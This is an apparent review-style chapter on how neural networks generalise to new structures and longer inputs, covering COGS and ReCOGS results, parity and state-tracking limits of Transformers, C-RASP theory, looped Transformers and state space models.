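Kim and Linzen measured the loss on held-out sentences every 500 steps and stopped training when it had not improved for five checks in a row. Csordás and colleagues removed this rule from the original code, and the Transformer's accuracy on the harder split rose from 35% to 65%.

A stopping rule of this kind detects improvement only under the training distribution. Once a network gets nearly every held-out sentence right, it has little left to gain there, so the rule ends the run, even though further training can still change its answers to unfamiliar sentences. In some of Csordás and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the harder split at the stopping point was less than half of what it later reached. Held-out accuracy is no better for choosing between designs, because they all score 100%.

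Csordás and colleagues recommend selecting models by their accuracy, rather than their loss, on a separate validation set of harder examples. On COGS and CFQ, both loss and accuracy on the harder split rose during training. This can happen because a confident mistake adds so much to the loss. Suppose the probability of one correct answer rises from 40% to 90%, so that the network now chooses it, while the probability of another falls from 10% to 0.1%. The network gets one more answer right, but its average loss rises from 1.6 to 3.5.

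Csordás and colleagues raised accuracy by 46 points, to 81%, and 30 of those points came from longer training. They also kept the learning rate constant, changed the embedding scaling and dropped label smoothing, which trains a network to leave some probability for wrong tokens.

A Transformer with absolute positions begins by adding a position vector to each word's vector, and embedding scaling concerns the relative size of the two. The entries of the position vectors lie between −1 and 1, so if the word vectors start out much smaller, the position vectors dominate the sum. The standard remedy is to multiply the word vectors by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. But the starting size of the word vectors also depends on the number of words in the vocabulary, which should have no bearing on it. Csordás and colleagues made the starting size depend only on $d$ and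 divided the position vectors by $\sqrt{d}$. With 512 entries, the position values then lie within about 0.04 of zero.

| | COGS, held-out | COGS, harder split | List operations, longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors scaled up | 100% | 78% | 47% |
| No scaling | 100% | 62% | 63% |
| Position vectors scaled down | 100% | 80% | 65% |

The last column is the productivity test of Hupkes and colleagues. Scaling up the word vectors was better than no scaling on one task and worse on the other, and the held-out scores on COGS showed no difference. Relative position encoding helped a lot on SCAN but added only one point on COGS. Csordás and colleagues had no harder validation set, so they had to study the test data, and the 81% may be slightly too high as a result.

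### What the average hides

A network that solved all 18 lexical cases and none of the structural ones would average 85.7%. The improved Transformer scored 81%, and Fu and Liu's language models scored 81% to 84% with and without reinforcement learning. These averages are all below 85.7%, so they are compatible with complete failure on new structures.

Yao and Koller (2022) broke the scores down by case in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*. They included BART and T5, two Transformers pre-trained on large amounts of text, and a model by Zheng and Lapata that also used pre-trained weights. LeAR and the AM parser have grammatical structure built in.

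| | Subject | Nested clauses | Nested phrases | Lexical | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, improved training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 81% |
| BART | 0% | 0% | 12% | 91% | 79% |
| T5 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 97% | 83% |
| Zheng and Lapata's model | 0% | 12% | 39% | 99% | 89% |
| LeAR | 93% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| AM parser | 78% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 98% |

All of the improvement from 35% to 81% was therefore lexical. Longer training showed that Transformers can handle known words in new roles better than the original results suggested, but it did not improve their performance on new structures. Zheng and Lapata tuned their model on examples from the harder split, so its scores on nested sentences are hard to compare with the others.

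The average can even rank systems in the opposite order from their scores on the structural cases. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, 2022) adapted the AM parser to COGS. The version in the table used pre-trained word vectors and 100 examples of each special word. With neither, the parser averaged 62.6%, far below the improved Transformer, because it often inserted the wrong word, such as "Emma" for "Charlie". It still scored 74.6% on the structural cases, where the Transformer scored zero.

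### How a parser handles a new structure

The AM parser builds the logical form from small pieces of a graph rather than writing it token by token. It assigns each word a piece and predicts a tree that determines how the pieces combine. A fixed procedure then assembles them with two operations. *Apply* puts one piece into an empty slot of another, for instance the cake into the theme slot of *burned*. *Modify* attaches an optional piece, such as "on the table", to a noun. A modified noun fits into the same slots as a plain one, so the procedure does not restrict "the cake on the table" to the object position.

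The built-in operations were not enough on their own. With pre-trained word vectors but no information about the distance between words, the parser scored 100% on nested clauses and only 41% on nested phrases. Each verb like *said* has one slot for a clause, so it is clear where the clause belongs. But a noun can take any number of phrases, and in "a ball in a bowl on the table" the parser had to learn that COGS always attaches a phrase to the noun just before it. When Weißenhorn and colleagues added the distance between words as an input, the score on nested phrases rose to 99%.

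The comparison with sequence-to-sequence networks is not entirely fair. The graphs leave out the order of the logical form's parts, and a separate program restores it afterwards. BART and T5 had to produce every part in the right order, with the right numbers, to get any credit.

### Does the notation cause the failure?

Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) argue in *ReCOGS* that COGS tests much that has nothing to do with meaning. Replacing `x_1` with `x_7` throughout a logical form leaves its meaning unchanged, but exact-match scoring marks the result wrong. Deeply nested sentences also require variable numbers that never occurred in training. When a prepositional phrase modifies the subject, the correct output attaches `nmod` to `x_1`, but no noun labelled `x_1` had a phrase attached in training.

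Their first experiment removed only the characters `x _`, which are the same in every variable. The Transformer's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 81.1% on isolated names used as objects, and from 74.4% to 91.9% on names that were subjects in training and objects in the test. In the original notation, a comma is usually followed by `x`, which makes a name there improbable. Without the `x`, probability is spread more evenly over the possible continuations. The change did not significantly improve accuracy on the structural cases.

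Wu and colleagues made further changes to the training data for those cases. They added filler words such as "um" and moved some objects to the front of the sentence, which broke the link between certain numbers and certain roles. Accuracy on the subject case rose from 0% to 20.5%, as Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) report in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. The notation is therefore part of the problem, but the models still got most of these sentences wrong.

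Wu and colleagues also proposed a revised dataset, ReCOGS, in which the numbers no longer follow word positions and "Mia ate a cake" becomes `Mia(3); cake(21); eat(6) AND agent(6,3) AND theme(6,21)`. They report that it is still hard for models. They reject a simpler notation without variables, on which models had scored much better, because it changes some meanings. For example, it represents "A zebra needs to walk" as if one zebra needed some zebra, possibly a different one, to walk.

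The strongest evidence that the notation isn't to blame comes from a task with no variables. Yao and Koller had BART and T5 label each word of a COGS sentence with its part of speech. Both scored 0% on the subject case and at most 19% on the nested ones. A baseline that gave each word its most frequent label from training scored at least 92% on all three.

T5's errors suggest that it had learned to treat whatever follows the first noun as the verb. This heuristic always works on the training sentences, because none of them has a phrase between the subject and its verb. It fails on "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", where T5 labelled *on* as a verb and its logical form made the tray the thing that was screamed.

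### What the encoder contains

Vegner and colleagues point out that a network can hold the right information and still fail a test. Yao and Koller trained a probe to recover which word was the agent or theme of which verb from the output of BART's encoder, the part that reads the sentence. The probe's training data included 60% of the harder split. On the rest, it got every relation right in 82% of subject-case sentences and over 90% of nested ones. With random vectors in place of the encoder's output, it scored 25% on the subject case. Yao and Koller conclude that the encoder captures the structure but the decoder, which writes the output, cannot use it.

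The same experiment also supports a less favourable reading, that the encoder represents "the cake on the table" differently as a subject and as an object. When the probe learned only from the ordinary training sentences, where such phrases are objects, it scored 0% on the subject case. If the two representations were the same, the probe should have worked on subjects too. The encoder's representation did contain the information, but the probe needed examples of the new structure to learn to extract it.

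Giving BART the correct parse tree along with each sentence did not help either. It still scored 0% on the subject case and 5% and 8% on the nested ones, so failure to identify sentence structure cannot be the only obstacle.

The result changed when Yao and Koller gave T5 an easier task, answering questions such as "What was burned?" with words from the sentence. T5 scored 100% on the subject case and at least 95% on the nested ones, but it could have done this by copying everything to the left of the verb. On questions that could be answered only by using a verb's agreement or tense, it scored 16% and 22%.

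### More kinds of noun phrase

Kim and Linzen suggested that Transformers and LSTMs need a stronger bias towards sentence structure. Li and colleagues extended COGS in 2023 with a dataset called SLOG and also found new structures harder than new words. Moisio and colleagues dispute that the architecture is the cause. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase: a name, a plain noun, and a noun with a phrase such as "on the mat". Training therefore gives a network plenty of evidence that nouns are interchangeable but hardly any that noun phrases are.

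They tested this on the subject case by adding other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, but never the kind used in the test. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it. The scores are means over 12 random seeds, with the standard deviation in percentage points.

| Added to training | Example | Accuracy on the subject case | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a cat on a mat (objects only) | 1.7% | 1.7 |
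| Participles on subjects | a dog eating a bone | 6.2% | 4.3 |
| Participles on objects | a cat chasing a mouse | 16.8% | 8.5 |
| Adjectives | a big dog | 26.0% | 13.7 |
| Relative clauses | a mouse that walked | 55.4% | 18.2 |
| Plurals | big dogs | 69.3% | 12.7 |
| Verb tenses | will walk | 73.3% | 10.2 |
| Two invented structures | dogs a1 a bone | 92.4% | 1.9 |

The amount of data does not explain the rise, because the first row already includes 60% more sentences than the original training set. Adding new tenses made little difference, as Moisio and colleagues predicted, since tenses add nothing to noun phrases. All these networks used a revised notation and were scored without regard to the order of the parts, but those changes alone had raised accuracy only from 0% to about 2%.

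The participles also test the notation argument. Wu and colleagues had added phrases like "a man painting the spaceship" to subjects and objects, which raised accuracy on the subject case to 24.7%. If the gain came from new numbers and word orders, adding the phrases to subjects alone should work just as well, since the test phrases are all on subjects. When Moisio and colleagues tried this in the original notation, accuracy was 0.2%, compared with 32.0% when the phrases were on objects too. The network apparently had to be trained on both kinds of phrase in the same position before it processed them alike.

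The last row of the table is weaker evidence than the others because similarity to the test structure may have contributed as much as variety. The invented word "a1" joins two nouns and becomes a relation between them, as *on* does, though under a different label. With only natural English additions, accuracy rose no higher than about 73%.

Researchers still disagree about whether the original subject case is a reasonable test. Jabbar and colleagues argued in 2025 that it is not well-posed, because nothing in the training data shows that a modified noun can be a subject. Moisio and colleagues reply that people readily understand long subjects whose exact structure they have never encountered. But people have had more evidence than the networks. Kim and Linzen found 13 modified subjects and more than 100 modified objects in a collection of speech to children, and nobody had tested whether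 people would generalise from objects alone.

To compare words and structures on equal terms, Moisio and colleagues made 120 versions of SCAN with similar amounts of data. In each version, a verb, the phrase pattern "opposite", and an invented command that reorders three phrases each appeared in only one simple training example. Accuracy on all three was about 0% to 3% when training included few alternatives of the same kind, and between 60% and 90% when it included many. Structures needed no more variety than words did. The result for "jump" fits the interchangeable-fragments account, since each added verb is further evidence that verbs can replace one another.

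The result conflicts with Keysers and colleagues' findings on CFQ, where accuracy fell as the combinations in training and test diverged. Each new structure in the SCAN training sets increased that divergence, but accuracy rose. The divergence measure does not capture whether the extra combinations in training help a network learn which parts are interchangeable.

Small Transformers trained from scratch on the original training data still fail on the subject case. Jabbar and colleagues found that pre-trained language models had no trouble with it, although BART and T5, which are also pre-trained, had scored 0%. Moisio and colleagues left the two nested cases out of their COGS experiments because the deeper sentences need variable names that never occur in training. Unseen names are probably not the only difficulty. In Kim and Linzen's original experiments, only 0.5% of the errors on nested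 sentences had the right structure with the wrong numbers. BART and T5 also failed on the same sentences when they only had to label the words.

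## Parity and running totals: what the architecture carries to longer inputs

Several factors can contribute to failures on the deeper sentences in COGS, and most are absent from the parity task, which is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Longer strings contain no new symbols or structures, and the answer is always one token, so a model cannot fail by ending its output too early.

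The simplest rule reads the string from left to right and remembers only whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. A zero leaves this state unchanged and a one switches it. For the string 10110, the states are:

| Token | start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones so far | even | odd | odd | even | odd | odd |

The rule has four transitions, one for each combination of state and token, and all four occur in strings of two tokens. A network that has learned them can apply them to a string of any length. The same method computes a running total modulo any number $m$, with $m$ states instead of two. Researchers call such tasks state tracking.

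A network also cannot predict parity from only part of the string. If the bits are random, a network that ignores even one token is right only half the time. High held-out accuracy therefore shows that the network uses every token, though its method may work only at the training lengths.

### Why averaging dilutes a single token

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, showed why attention's weighted averages make parity difficult on long strings. A head gives each of $n$ positions a score $a_j$, which determines its attention weight. If every score lies between $-B$ and $B$, no weight can exceed a fixed multiple of $1/n$:

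$$\frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_i e^{a_i}} \le \frac{e^{2B}}{n}.$$

Now suppose that one token changes, anywhere except at the final position, where the network reads off its answer:

1. The vector at the changed position may change a lot.
2. Every other position takes at most $e^{2B}/n$ of its average from there, so its own vector changes by an amount proportional to $1/n$.
3. The processing after attention can enlarge a change by at most a fixed factor, and the network has a fixed number of layers.
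4. The vector at the final position therefore also changes by an amount proportional to $1/n$.

The simplest case is an attention head that gives all positions equal weight, so its output is the share of ones. Changing a single zero to a one always flips the parity, but it changes this share less in longer inputs. The share rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in an input of ten tokens, but only from 0.500 to 0.501 in an input of a thousand.

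The argument assumes that the number of layers and heads stays the same as strings get longer, that the scores are bounded, and that the later processing steps turn nearly equal inputs into nearly equal outputs. It limits the network's confidence rather than its accuracy. A network that gives "odd" a probability of 50.1% on odd strings and 49.9% on even ones classifies every string correctly. Hahn proved that the loss approaches that of guessing as strings get longer, and explained that an equally strong proof about accuracy would settle a major open problem in computational complexity. The limit does not apply to a recurrent network, because one changed token can flip its final state however long the string is.

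Hahn proved a stronger result for hard attention, in which each head uses only the position with the highest score. For any such Transformer, one can fix a small share of the tokens so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the others, however long the input is. Because parity depends on every token, changing one of the ignored tokens changes the parity but not the output. Hard attention can still handle some other tasks on long strings, such as checking that a string contains only ones, because a head only has to find a single zero.

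### A solution that training does not find

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives explicit weights for a two-layer Transformer that computes parity correctly at every length. The input is a start token at position 0 followed by the string, with $n$ positions in total. The position encoding gives each position $i$ two numbers. The first is $i/n$, and the second is $+1$ if $i$ is even and $-1$ if it is odd.

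1. A head in the first layer gives all positions equal weight. If the string has $k$ ones, this yields $k/n$.
2. Each position then compares $k/n$ with its own $i/n$. The combination $\max(0, k-i-1) - 2\max(0, k-i) + \max(0, k-i+1)$, divided by $n$, equals $1/n$ at position $k$ and zero everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position is odd or even, which is the parity of the string.

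The network thus turns a count into a place in the string and reads the parity of that place from the position encoding. When $n$ is even, its final score is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and a positive score means "odd". With $c = 1$, the network gives the correct answer a probability of 52.4% at $n = 4$ and about 50.00004% at $n = 1{,}000$. Chiang and Cholak ran it on strings of up to 1,000 tokens and it made no mistakes, but its loss approached that of guessing, as Hahn's result predicts.

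Layer normalisation, a standard part of Transformers, can restore the model's confidence. It rescales each vector to a fixed size, so even a tiny difference becomes a large one. This breaks Hahn's assumption that nearly equal inputs produce nearly equal outputs. In practice, programmers add a small constant to the formula to avoid dividing by zero. The loss then still grows with input length, but it stays lower than without normalisation.

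Chiang and Cholak also tried to train Transformers on parity but failed, as earlier researchers had. Weights that compute parity exist, so the failure must be at least partly because training does not find them.

They could study the dilution separately with an easier task, deciding whether a string begins with a one. Here the network needs to attend to only one position. If that position's score exceeds the others by $c$, its weight is

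$$\frac{e^c}{e^c + n - 1}.$$

With $c = 5$, the weight is 0.89 at 20 positions but 0.13 at 1,000. Transformers trained on short strings often failed on longer ones, even though the answer depends on a single token in a fixed place. Multiplying all attention scores by $\log n$ changes $e^c$ to $n^c$, so for any $c$ above 1 the weight approaches 1 as strings get longer. This change solved the problem and also improved machine translation of sentences longer than those in training. Dilution can therefore hide a rule a network has learned, but removing it did not make parity learnable.

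### Fifteen tasks on longer inputs

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) compared parity with 14 other tasks. They trained 20,910 networks on sequences of 1 to 40 tokens and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. They sorted the tasks by the kind of machine needed to solve them. The four regular tasks, including parity, require only a fixed number of states. The four context-free tasks require a stack, and the seven context-sensitive tasks require a tape on which the machine can reach every cell.

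The models tested included a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, a Transformer, and recurrent networks with an added stack or tape. A network counted as solving a task if it got at least 90% of output tokens right on the longer sequences. The first three rows of the table show the number of tasks solved, and the others show accuracy.

| | Plain recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
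|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular tasks (4) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Context-free tasks (4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Context-sensitive tasks (7) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Parity | 100% | 100% | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing a string | 62% | 61% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing a string twice | 50% | 58% | 53% | 53% | 100% |
| Sorting symbols | 28% | 99% | 92% | 78% | 71% |

The recurrent networks mostly fit the hierarchy, and the memory available to them predicts which tasks they can solve on longer inputs. The LSTM also sorts well, since it can count how often each symbol occurs and write out that many copies. The Transformer fits the hierarchy poorly. It fails three of the easiest tasks but nearly matches the LSTM at sorting.

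The one regular task that the Transformer solved asks whether a string of two symbols switches from one to the other an even number of times. The answer is "yes" exactly when the first and last symbols are the same, so a Transformer can solve the task without using the symbols in between. Parity is harder because its answer depends on every symbol.

Delétang and colleagues suggest that position encodings cause the Transformer's failures, because longer sequences contain unfamiliar positions. That cannot fully explain the result on parity, where token order doesn't matter and a Transformer could do without position encodings. The researchers tested five options, including no encoding, and the best still scored only 52% on parity.

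They also examined the internal states of a recurrent network that had solved parity and found four clusters, one for each combination of the running result and the last token. Two states would have been enough, but these four also compute parity correctly. Together with the network's accuracy on inputs more than ten times the training length, this is strong evidence that it had learned the rule.

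The failures are weaker evidence. Delétang and colleagues report the best of ten random seeds, so a low score means no run succeeded, but other training methods might work. In the reversing task, a network with a fixed-size state might also run out of memory, as with deeply nested brackets.

### Shortcuts that work up to a fixed length

A Transformer with six layers cannot update a state once for each of 40 tokens in a single pass, so if it gets such strings right, it must combine the tokens in another way. Liu and colleagues found that Transformers solve state-tracking tasks at the training lengths by working on many parts of the sequence in parallel (*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, 2023, cited in Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, 2026).

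A procedure of this kind could compute parity by finding the parity of neighbouring pairs of tokens in the first layer, combining pairs into groups of four in the second, and doubling the group size in each later layer. After $D$ layers, each group covers $2^D$ tokens. A six-layer model using this procedure would be correct on any string of up to 64 tokens, so it would score 100% on a held-out test with lengths up to 40. A string of 65 tokens would need a seventh layer.

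This shortcut is a heuristic because it relies on strings staying within a certain length. Unlike the linear rule for English questions or the overlap heuristic for entailment, it uses all the relevant information and can be exactly right on every string in its range, so test strings of ordinary length with misleading cues could not expose it.

### One procedure or one for each length?

Ebrahimi and colleagues asked whether networks learn a single procedure for all the lengths they are trained on. Their main task was to add up a sequence of numbers modulo $m$, which is parity when $m = 2$. They compared a six-layer Transformer with an LSTM and with a state space model whose updates can mix all the entries of its state. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set that let at least one of 15 runs succeed on held-out sequences of the same lengths. The search took more than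 200,000 training runs.

The table gives that number for parity, with lengths drawn evenly from 2 up to a maximum. The networks in the first three rows learned only from the final answer, while those in the other rows also had to output the running total after every token.

| | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, final answer | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
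| LSTM, final answer | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| State space model, final answer | 6 | 27 | 38 | 70 |
| Transformer, running totals | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM, running totals | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| State space model, running totals | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With running totals, a recurrent network can learn from just one or two strings, since a string of 30 tokens usually contains many examples of all four transitions. Longer strings only add more examples of the same transitions, so the recurrent networks need no more data as the maximum length rises. The Transformer needs far more data as the length rises, as we would expect if it had to learn something new for each length. The figures make all three networks look better than they are, because one successful run out of 15 was enough to count as a success.

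Ebrahimi and colleagues then tested the networks on sequences twice as long as the longest in training. The Transformers scored close to chance in every setting, even when they had learned to write out the running totals. When trained to output a running total after every token, both recurrent networks scored almost 100% in most settings. When trained to output only the final answer, their results depended more on the details of training. For example, the LSTM generalised to the longer parity sequences when the longest training sequences had 20 tokens, but not when they had 30.

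Recurrent networks also failed at twice the training length when they had to output the running totals *after* reading the whole sequence. This requires storing every input token in a fixed-size state, which is a different problem from keeping a running total. Recurrence helped when the network could update its state with each token and then discard the token.

To measure how much a network carries over from one length to another, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined the sharing factor

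$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}.$$

$N_n$ is the number of training sequences a separate network needs to learn only sequences of length $n$, and $N_{\text{joint}}$ is the number one network needs to learn all lengths from 2 to $L$. If learning one length helps with another, the single network needs less data than the separate ones combined, and $\kappa$ is above 1. A value near 1 suggests the network learns each length from scratch.

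For addition modulo 5 with lengths up to 10, the Transformers' sharing factor was about 1 or lower in all formats. It was 0.28 when they wrote out the running totals after the input, so one network for all lengths needed 3.6 times as much data as nine separate networks combined. The solutions for different lengths apparently interfered with one another. The LSTM and the state space model had factors far above 1, except in the format that required them to store the input. The same pattern appeared in combining reorderings of five objects, a task where the order of the steps matters. Networks with high sharing factors also did well on longer sequences.

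This is the best evidence in the parity experiments that the Transformers had learned no general rule. They also had difficulty at the training lengths, where every position was familiar and dilution was no worse than in training. However, Ebrahimi and colleagues inferred separate solutions from the amount of data needed and did not identify them in the weights.

They explain the difference by what they call an induction bias, after proof by induction. Everything a recurrent network uses to predict the next output has to pass through its current state $h_t$:

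$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t, h_t) = p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t).$$

A recurrent network cannot go back to earlier tokens, which pushes it to include each token in its state as soon as the token arrives. It applies the same update at every step. A Transformer can go back to all the earlier tokens, so it has no such pressure to learn a reusable update.

### Which tasks should extend to longer inputs

On some tasks, such as sorting, Transformers generalise to inputs well beyond the training lengths. One theory predicts which tasks these are from the procedures that attention can carry out at every length. It builds on RASP, a programming language designed in 2021 to reflect what Transformers can compute. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues conjectured that Transformers generalise to longer inputs on a task if and only if a short program for it exists in RASP-L, a restricted version of the language. Their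 experiments supported the conjecture.

Huang and colleagues turned the conjecture into a theorem in 2025, using another version called C-RASP. According to the summary in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026), an idealised procedure for choosing a Transformer from training data eventually generalises to all lengths for exactly the languages that C-RASP programs can define. The theorem does not establish how long the training strings must be or whether ordinary training would choose the same Transformer.

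A C-RASP program counts how many positions up to the current one meet a condition. It can compare a weighted sum of such counts with a constant, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues give a program for strings with one kind of bracket, nested at most four deep:

1. At each position, subtract the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones, and check that the result lies between 0 and 4.
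2. Check that this was true at every position.
3. At the end of the string, check that the two counts are equal.

The program does not depend on the length of the string, so the theory predicts that a Transformer can learn these brackets from short strings and generalise to long ones.

No C-RASP program exists for parity. A short argument from the definition shows this, using strings that consist only of ones:

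1. A basic condition such as "this token is a one" is true at every position.
2. Take any condition that stops changing after some position. From there on, the number of positions that meet it either stays the same or rises by one with each token.
3. A weighted sum of such counts eventually follows a straight line. Its comparison with a constant must therefore also stop changing at some point.
4. Combining such conditions with "and", "or" and "not" gives another condition that stops changing.

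The program's final answer is a condition built up in this way, so it must be the same, either "odd" or "even", for all long enough strings of ones, even though the correct answer changes with every extra token. Chiang and Cholak's Transformer does not contradict this, because its position encoding marks even and odd positions, which is information these programs don't have.

### How long the training strings must be

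For a task that does have a program, Huang and colleagues' theorem only guarantees that *some* training length is enough. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculated such a length for idealised one-layer Transformers. If two of these networks differ by at most $\epsilon$ on every string of up to $N$ tokens, they differ by at most a constant multiple of $\epsilon$ on all longer strings, provided that $N$ is of the order of

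$$\max\left\{2^{p/\gamma},\; \frac{L^2\,\Delta^7\,|\Sigma|^6\,\tau^2}{\epsilon^2}\right\}.$$

$|\Sigma|$ is the number of different tokens, $L$ measures the size of the weights, $p$ is the number of bits of precision, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores. The position encoding must repeat every $\Delta$ positions, and any other effect of position must depend only on distance and vanish beyond $\tau$ tokens. The networks also multiply their attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, much as Chiang and Cholak did.

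The first term can grow very quickly. With 8 bits of precision, it is 256 when the gap is 1 and 65,536 when the gap is 0.5. The bound gives only the order of growth, so it does not determine how many tokens a real network needs.

The proof replaces each long string with a short one that has nearly the same proportion of each token among the positions that receive attention. Each network gives nearly the same output for both strings, so if the networks agree on the short string, they also agree on the long one. This cannot work for every task. In parity, for example, ten tokens with five ones and twenty tokens with ten ones have the same proportions, but only the first string has an odd number of ones. Izzo and colleagues also proved a bound for two-layer Transformers, this time assuming unlimited precision.

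In March 2026, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that no general formula for the training length can exist once C-RASP programs have two layers of counting. Such a formula would take a limit on the size of the program and return a length $N$, such that any two programs within the limit that ever disagree would disagree on some string of at most $N$ tokens. Their proof leads from this to a contradiction:

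1. With such a formula, a computer could find out whether a program accepts any string at all. It would compare the program with one that rejects everything, and check all strings up to length $N$.
2. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show how to write a program that accepts a string only if the numbers of its different letters solve a given system of equations in whole numbers.
3. The computer could then decide whether any such system has a solution. Mathematicians proved decades ago that no algorithm can do this.

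The result concerns the worst case over all programs of a given size and assumes that precision inside attention grows with input length. Many individual tasks need only short strings. Chen and colleagues had shown in 2025 that a computable length exists for programs with one layer of counting. For Transformers with fixed precision, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues found that a length exponential in program size is always enough and sometimes necessary.

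The bracket program shows how a learner can need long strings to identify a small program. To distinguish a maximum depth of 4 from a maximum depth of 5, it needs a string with five brackets open at once, which has at least 10 characters. To distinguish 1,000 from 1,001, it needs at least 2,002 characters. But writing 1,000 takes only 10 bits, and each extra bit doubles the depth that the program can specify.

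Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, published in October, added the number of training strings to the calculation. They studied fixed-precision Transformers without position encodings, trained on $N$ random strings of up to $K$ tokens. The learner picks a network that fits all the training strings, either any such network or one drawn at random from all those that fit. With high probability, its error on strings of any greater length is at most

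$$\frac{\text{constant}}{N \cdot a_C(K)}, \qquad a_C(K) = \Pr\big(\text{Binomial}(K, 1/s) \ge C\big).$$

Here, $s$ is the number of different tokens, and $C$ depends on the sizes of the trained network and the task. Such a Transformer works like a machine that moves through a series of stages and never returns to one it has left. $C$ limits the number of stages, and $a_C(K)$ is a lower bound on the chance that a random string is long enough to reach the last stage. Strings that end before then may not show how the machine behaves in later stages.

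Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and $C$ is 10. With strings of 10 tokens, $a_C(K)$ is about 0.001, and with strings of 20 tokens it is 0.59. Doubling the length therefore lowers the bound as much as using 600 times as many strings would. Beyond 40 tokens, extra length hardly helps, because $a_C(K)$ is already close to 1. Henry and colleagues proved that for some tasks the error depends on the length and number of strings in this way, and they report that their experiments support the prediction.

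None of this helps with parity, because the two-state solution repeatedly returns to states it has left. No fixed-precision Transformer without position encodings can compute parity at every length, so training on longer strings cannot produce one that does. All of these bounds also assume that the learner fits its training data perfectly, which gradient-based training may not do.

### Adding recurrence back

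Looped Transformers repeat a group of layers, much as the Universal Transformer repeats a single layer, so they can apply more computation to longer inputs without adding weights. This removes one of Hahn's conditions, the fixed number of layers. Liang, Jin and Pan examined how two such designs generalise to longer inputs in *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026). Each input gave a starting state and a list of operations, and the final state was the only training signal. Parity is the smallest such task, with two states and the operations "keep" and "switch".

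The first design adds the original input back in at every pass,

$$h^{(t+1)} = B(h^{(t)} + e),$$

where $e$ is the embedded input and $B$ is the shared group of layers. It runs for as many passes as the input has tokens. The second design receives the input only once, and the number of passes does not depend on the length of the input. Liang and colleagues trained both on inputs of up to 12 tokens and studied them mainly on a task in which a network starts from one entity and follows a chain of relations to another.

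The first design kept the current entity at the answer position, and its attention moved forward by one relation per pass. On inputs of 15 tokens, Liang and colleagues could read the correct intermediate entity from that position every time. When they replaced the stored entity with one from another example, the network usually applied the next relation to the new entity, even on inputs longer than those in training. The second design passed the entity along the list, from each relation's position to the next.

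They also found a signal that marks whether the first design has already used a relation. At the 14th position of 20-token inputs, replacing a relation's internal state with its later, used state reduced the share of correct steps to 9.4%. Adding the "not yet used" signal raised it to 93.8%, matching the untouched network, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The signal therefore worked at positions absent from training, which is much more direct evidence of a reusable procedure than accuracy alone.

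Both designs still became unreliable on much longer inputs. In the first, the stored state and the progress signal deteriorated, while the second passed on intermediate states less and less reliably. Neither corrected its mistakes well, so errors built up. These networks had learned a repeatable step and failed because they carried it out too many times. Earlier work on looped Transformers had found that too many passes can turn a right answer into a wrong one. But Liang and colleagues also found correct answers on long inputs without the expected intermediate states, so success at greater lengths does not prove that a network followed every step.

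Another option is to combine attention with recurrent layers. The recurrent layers can carry a running total, while attention can retrieve earlier tokens that a fixed-size state would lose. Not every recurrent layer is suitable, though. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that most state space models also fail to track states on longer sequences, and in their own tests Mamba shared little more between lengths than the Transformer did. Their successful model updates its state by

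$$h_t = A_{x_t} h_{t-1},$$

with a different matrix $A$ for each token. For parity, let the state be $(1, 0)$ for "even" and $(0, 1)$ for "odd". Then

$$A_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$A_0$ leaves the state unchanged and $A_1$ swaps its two entries. Mamba scales each entry separately, so it is faster but cannot swap them. For a state of 256 entries, a full matrix contains 65,536 numbers, while separate scaling uses 256.

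Phan and colleagues reported in 2025 that Transformer-recurrent hybrids generalised better to longer inputs when training of the attention part began later. A plausible reason is that attention otherwise learns a shortcut that works at the training lengths before the recurrent layers learn to carry the state, so a network may not use a suitable recurrent layer even when it has one.

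## Sorting and arithmetic: inspecting which procedure was learned

Unlike parity, sorting has a short program that attention can carry out at every length, so a Transformer trained to sort short lists should be able to sort longer ones. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, found that whether it does can depend on the network's initial weights.

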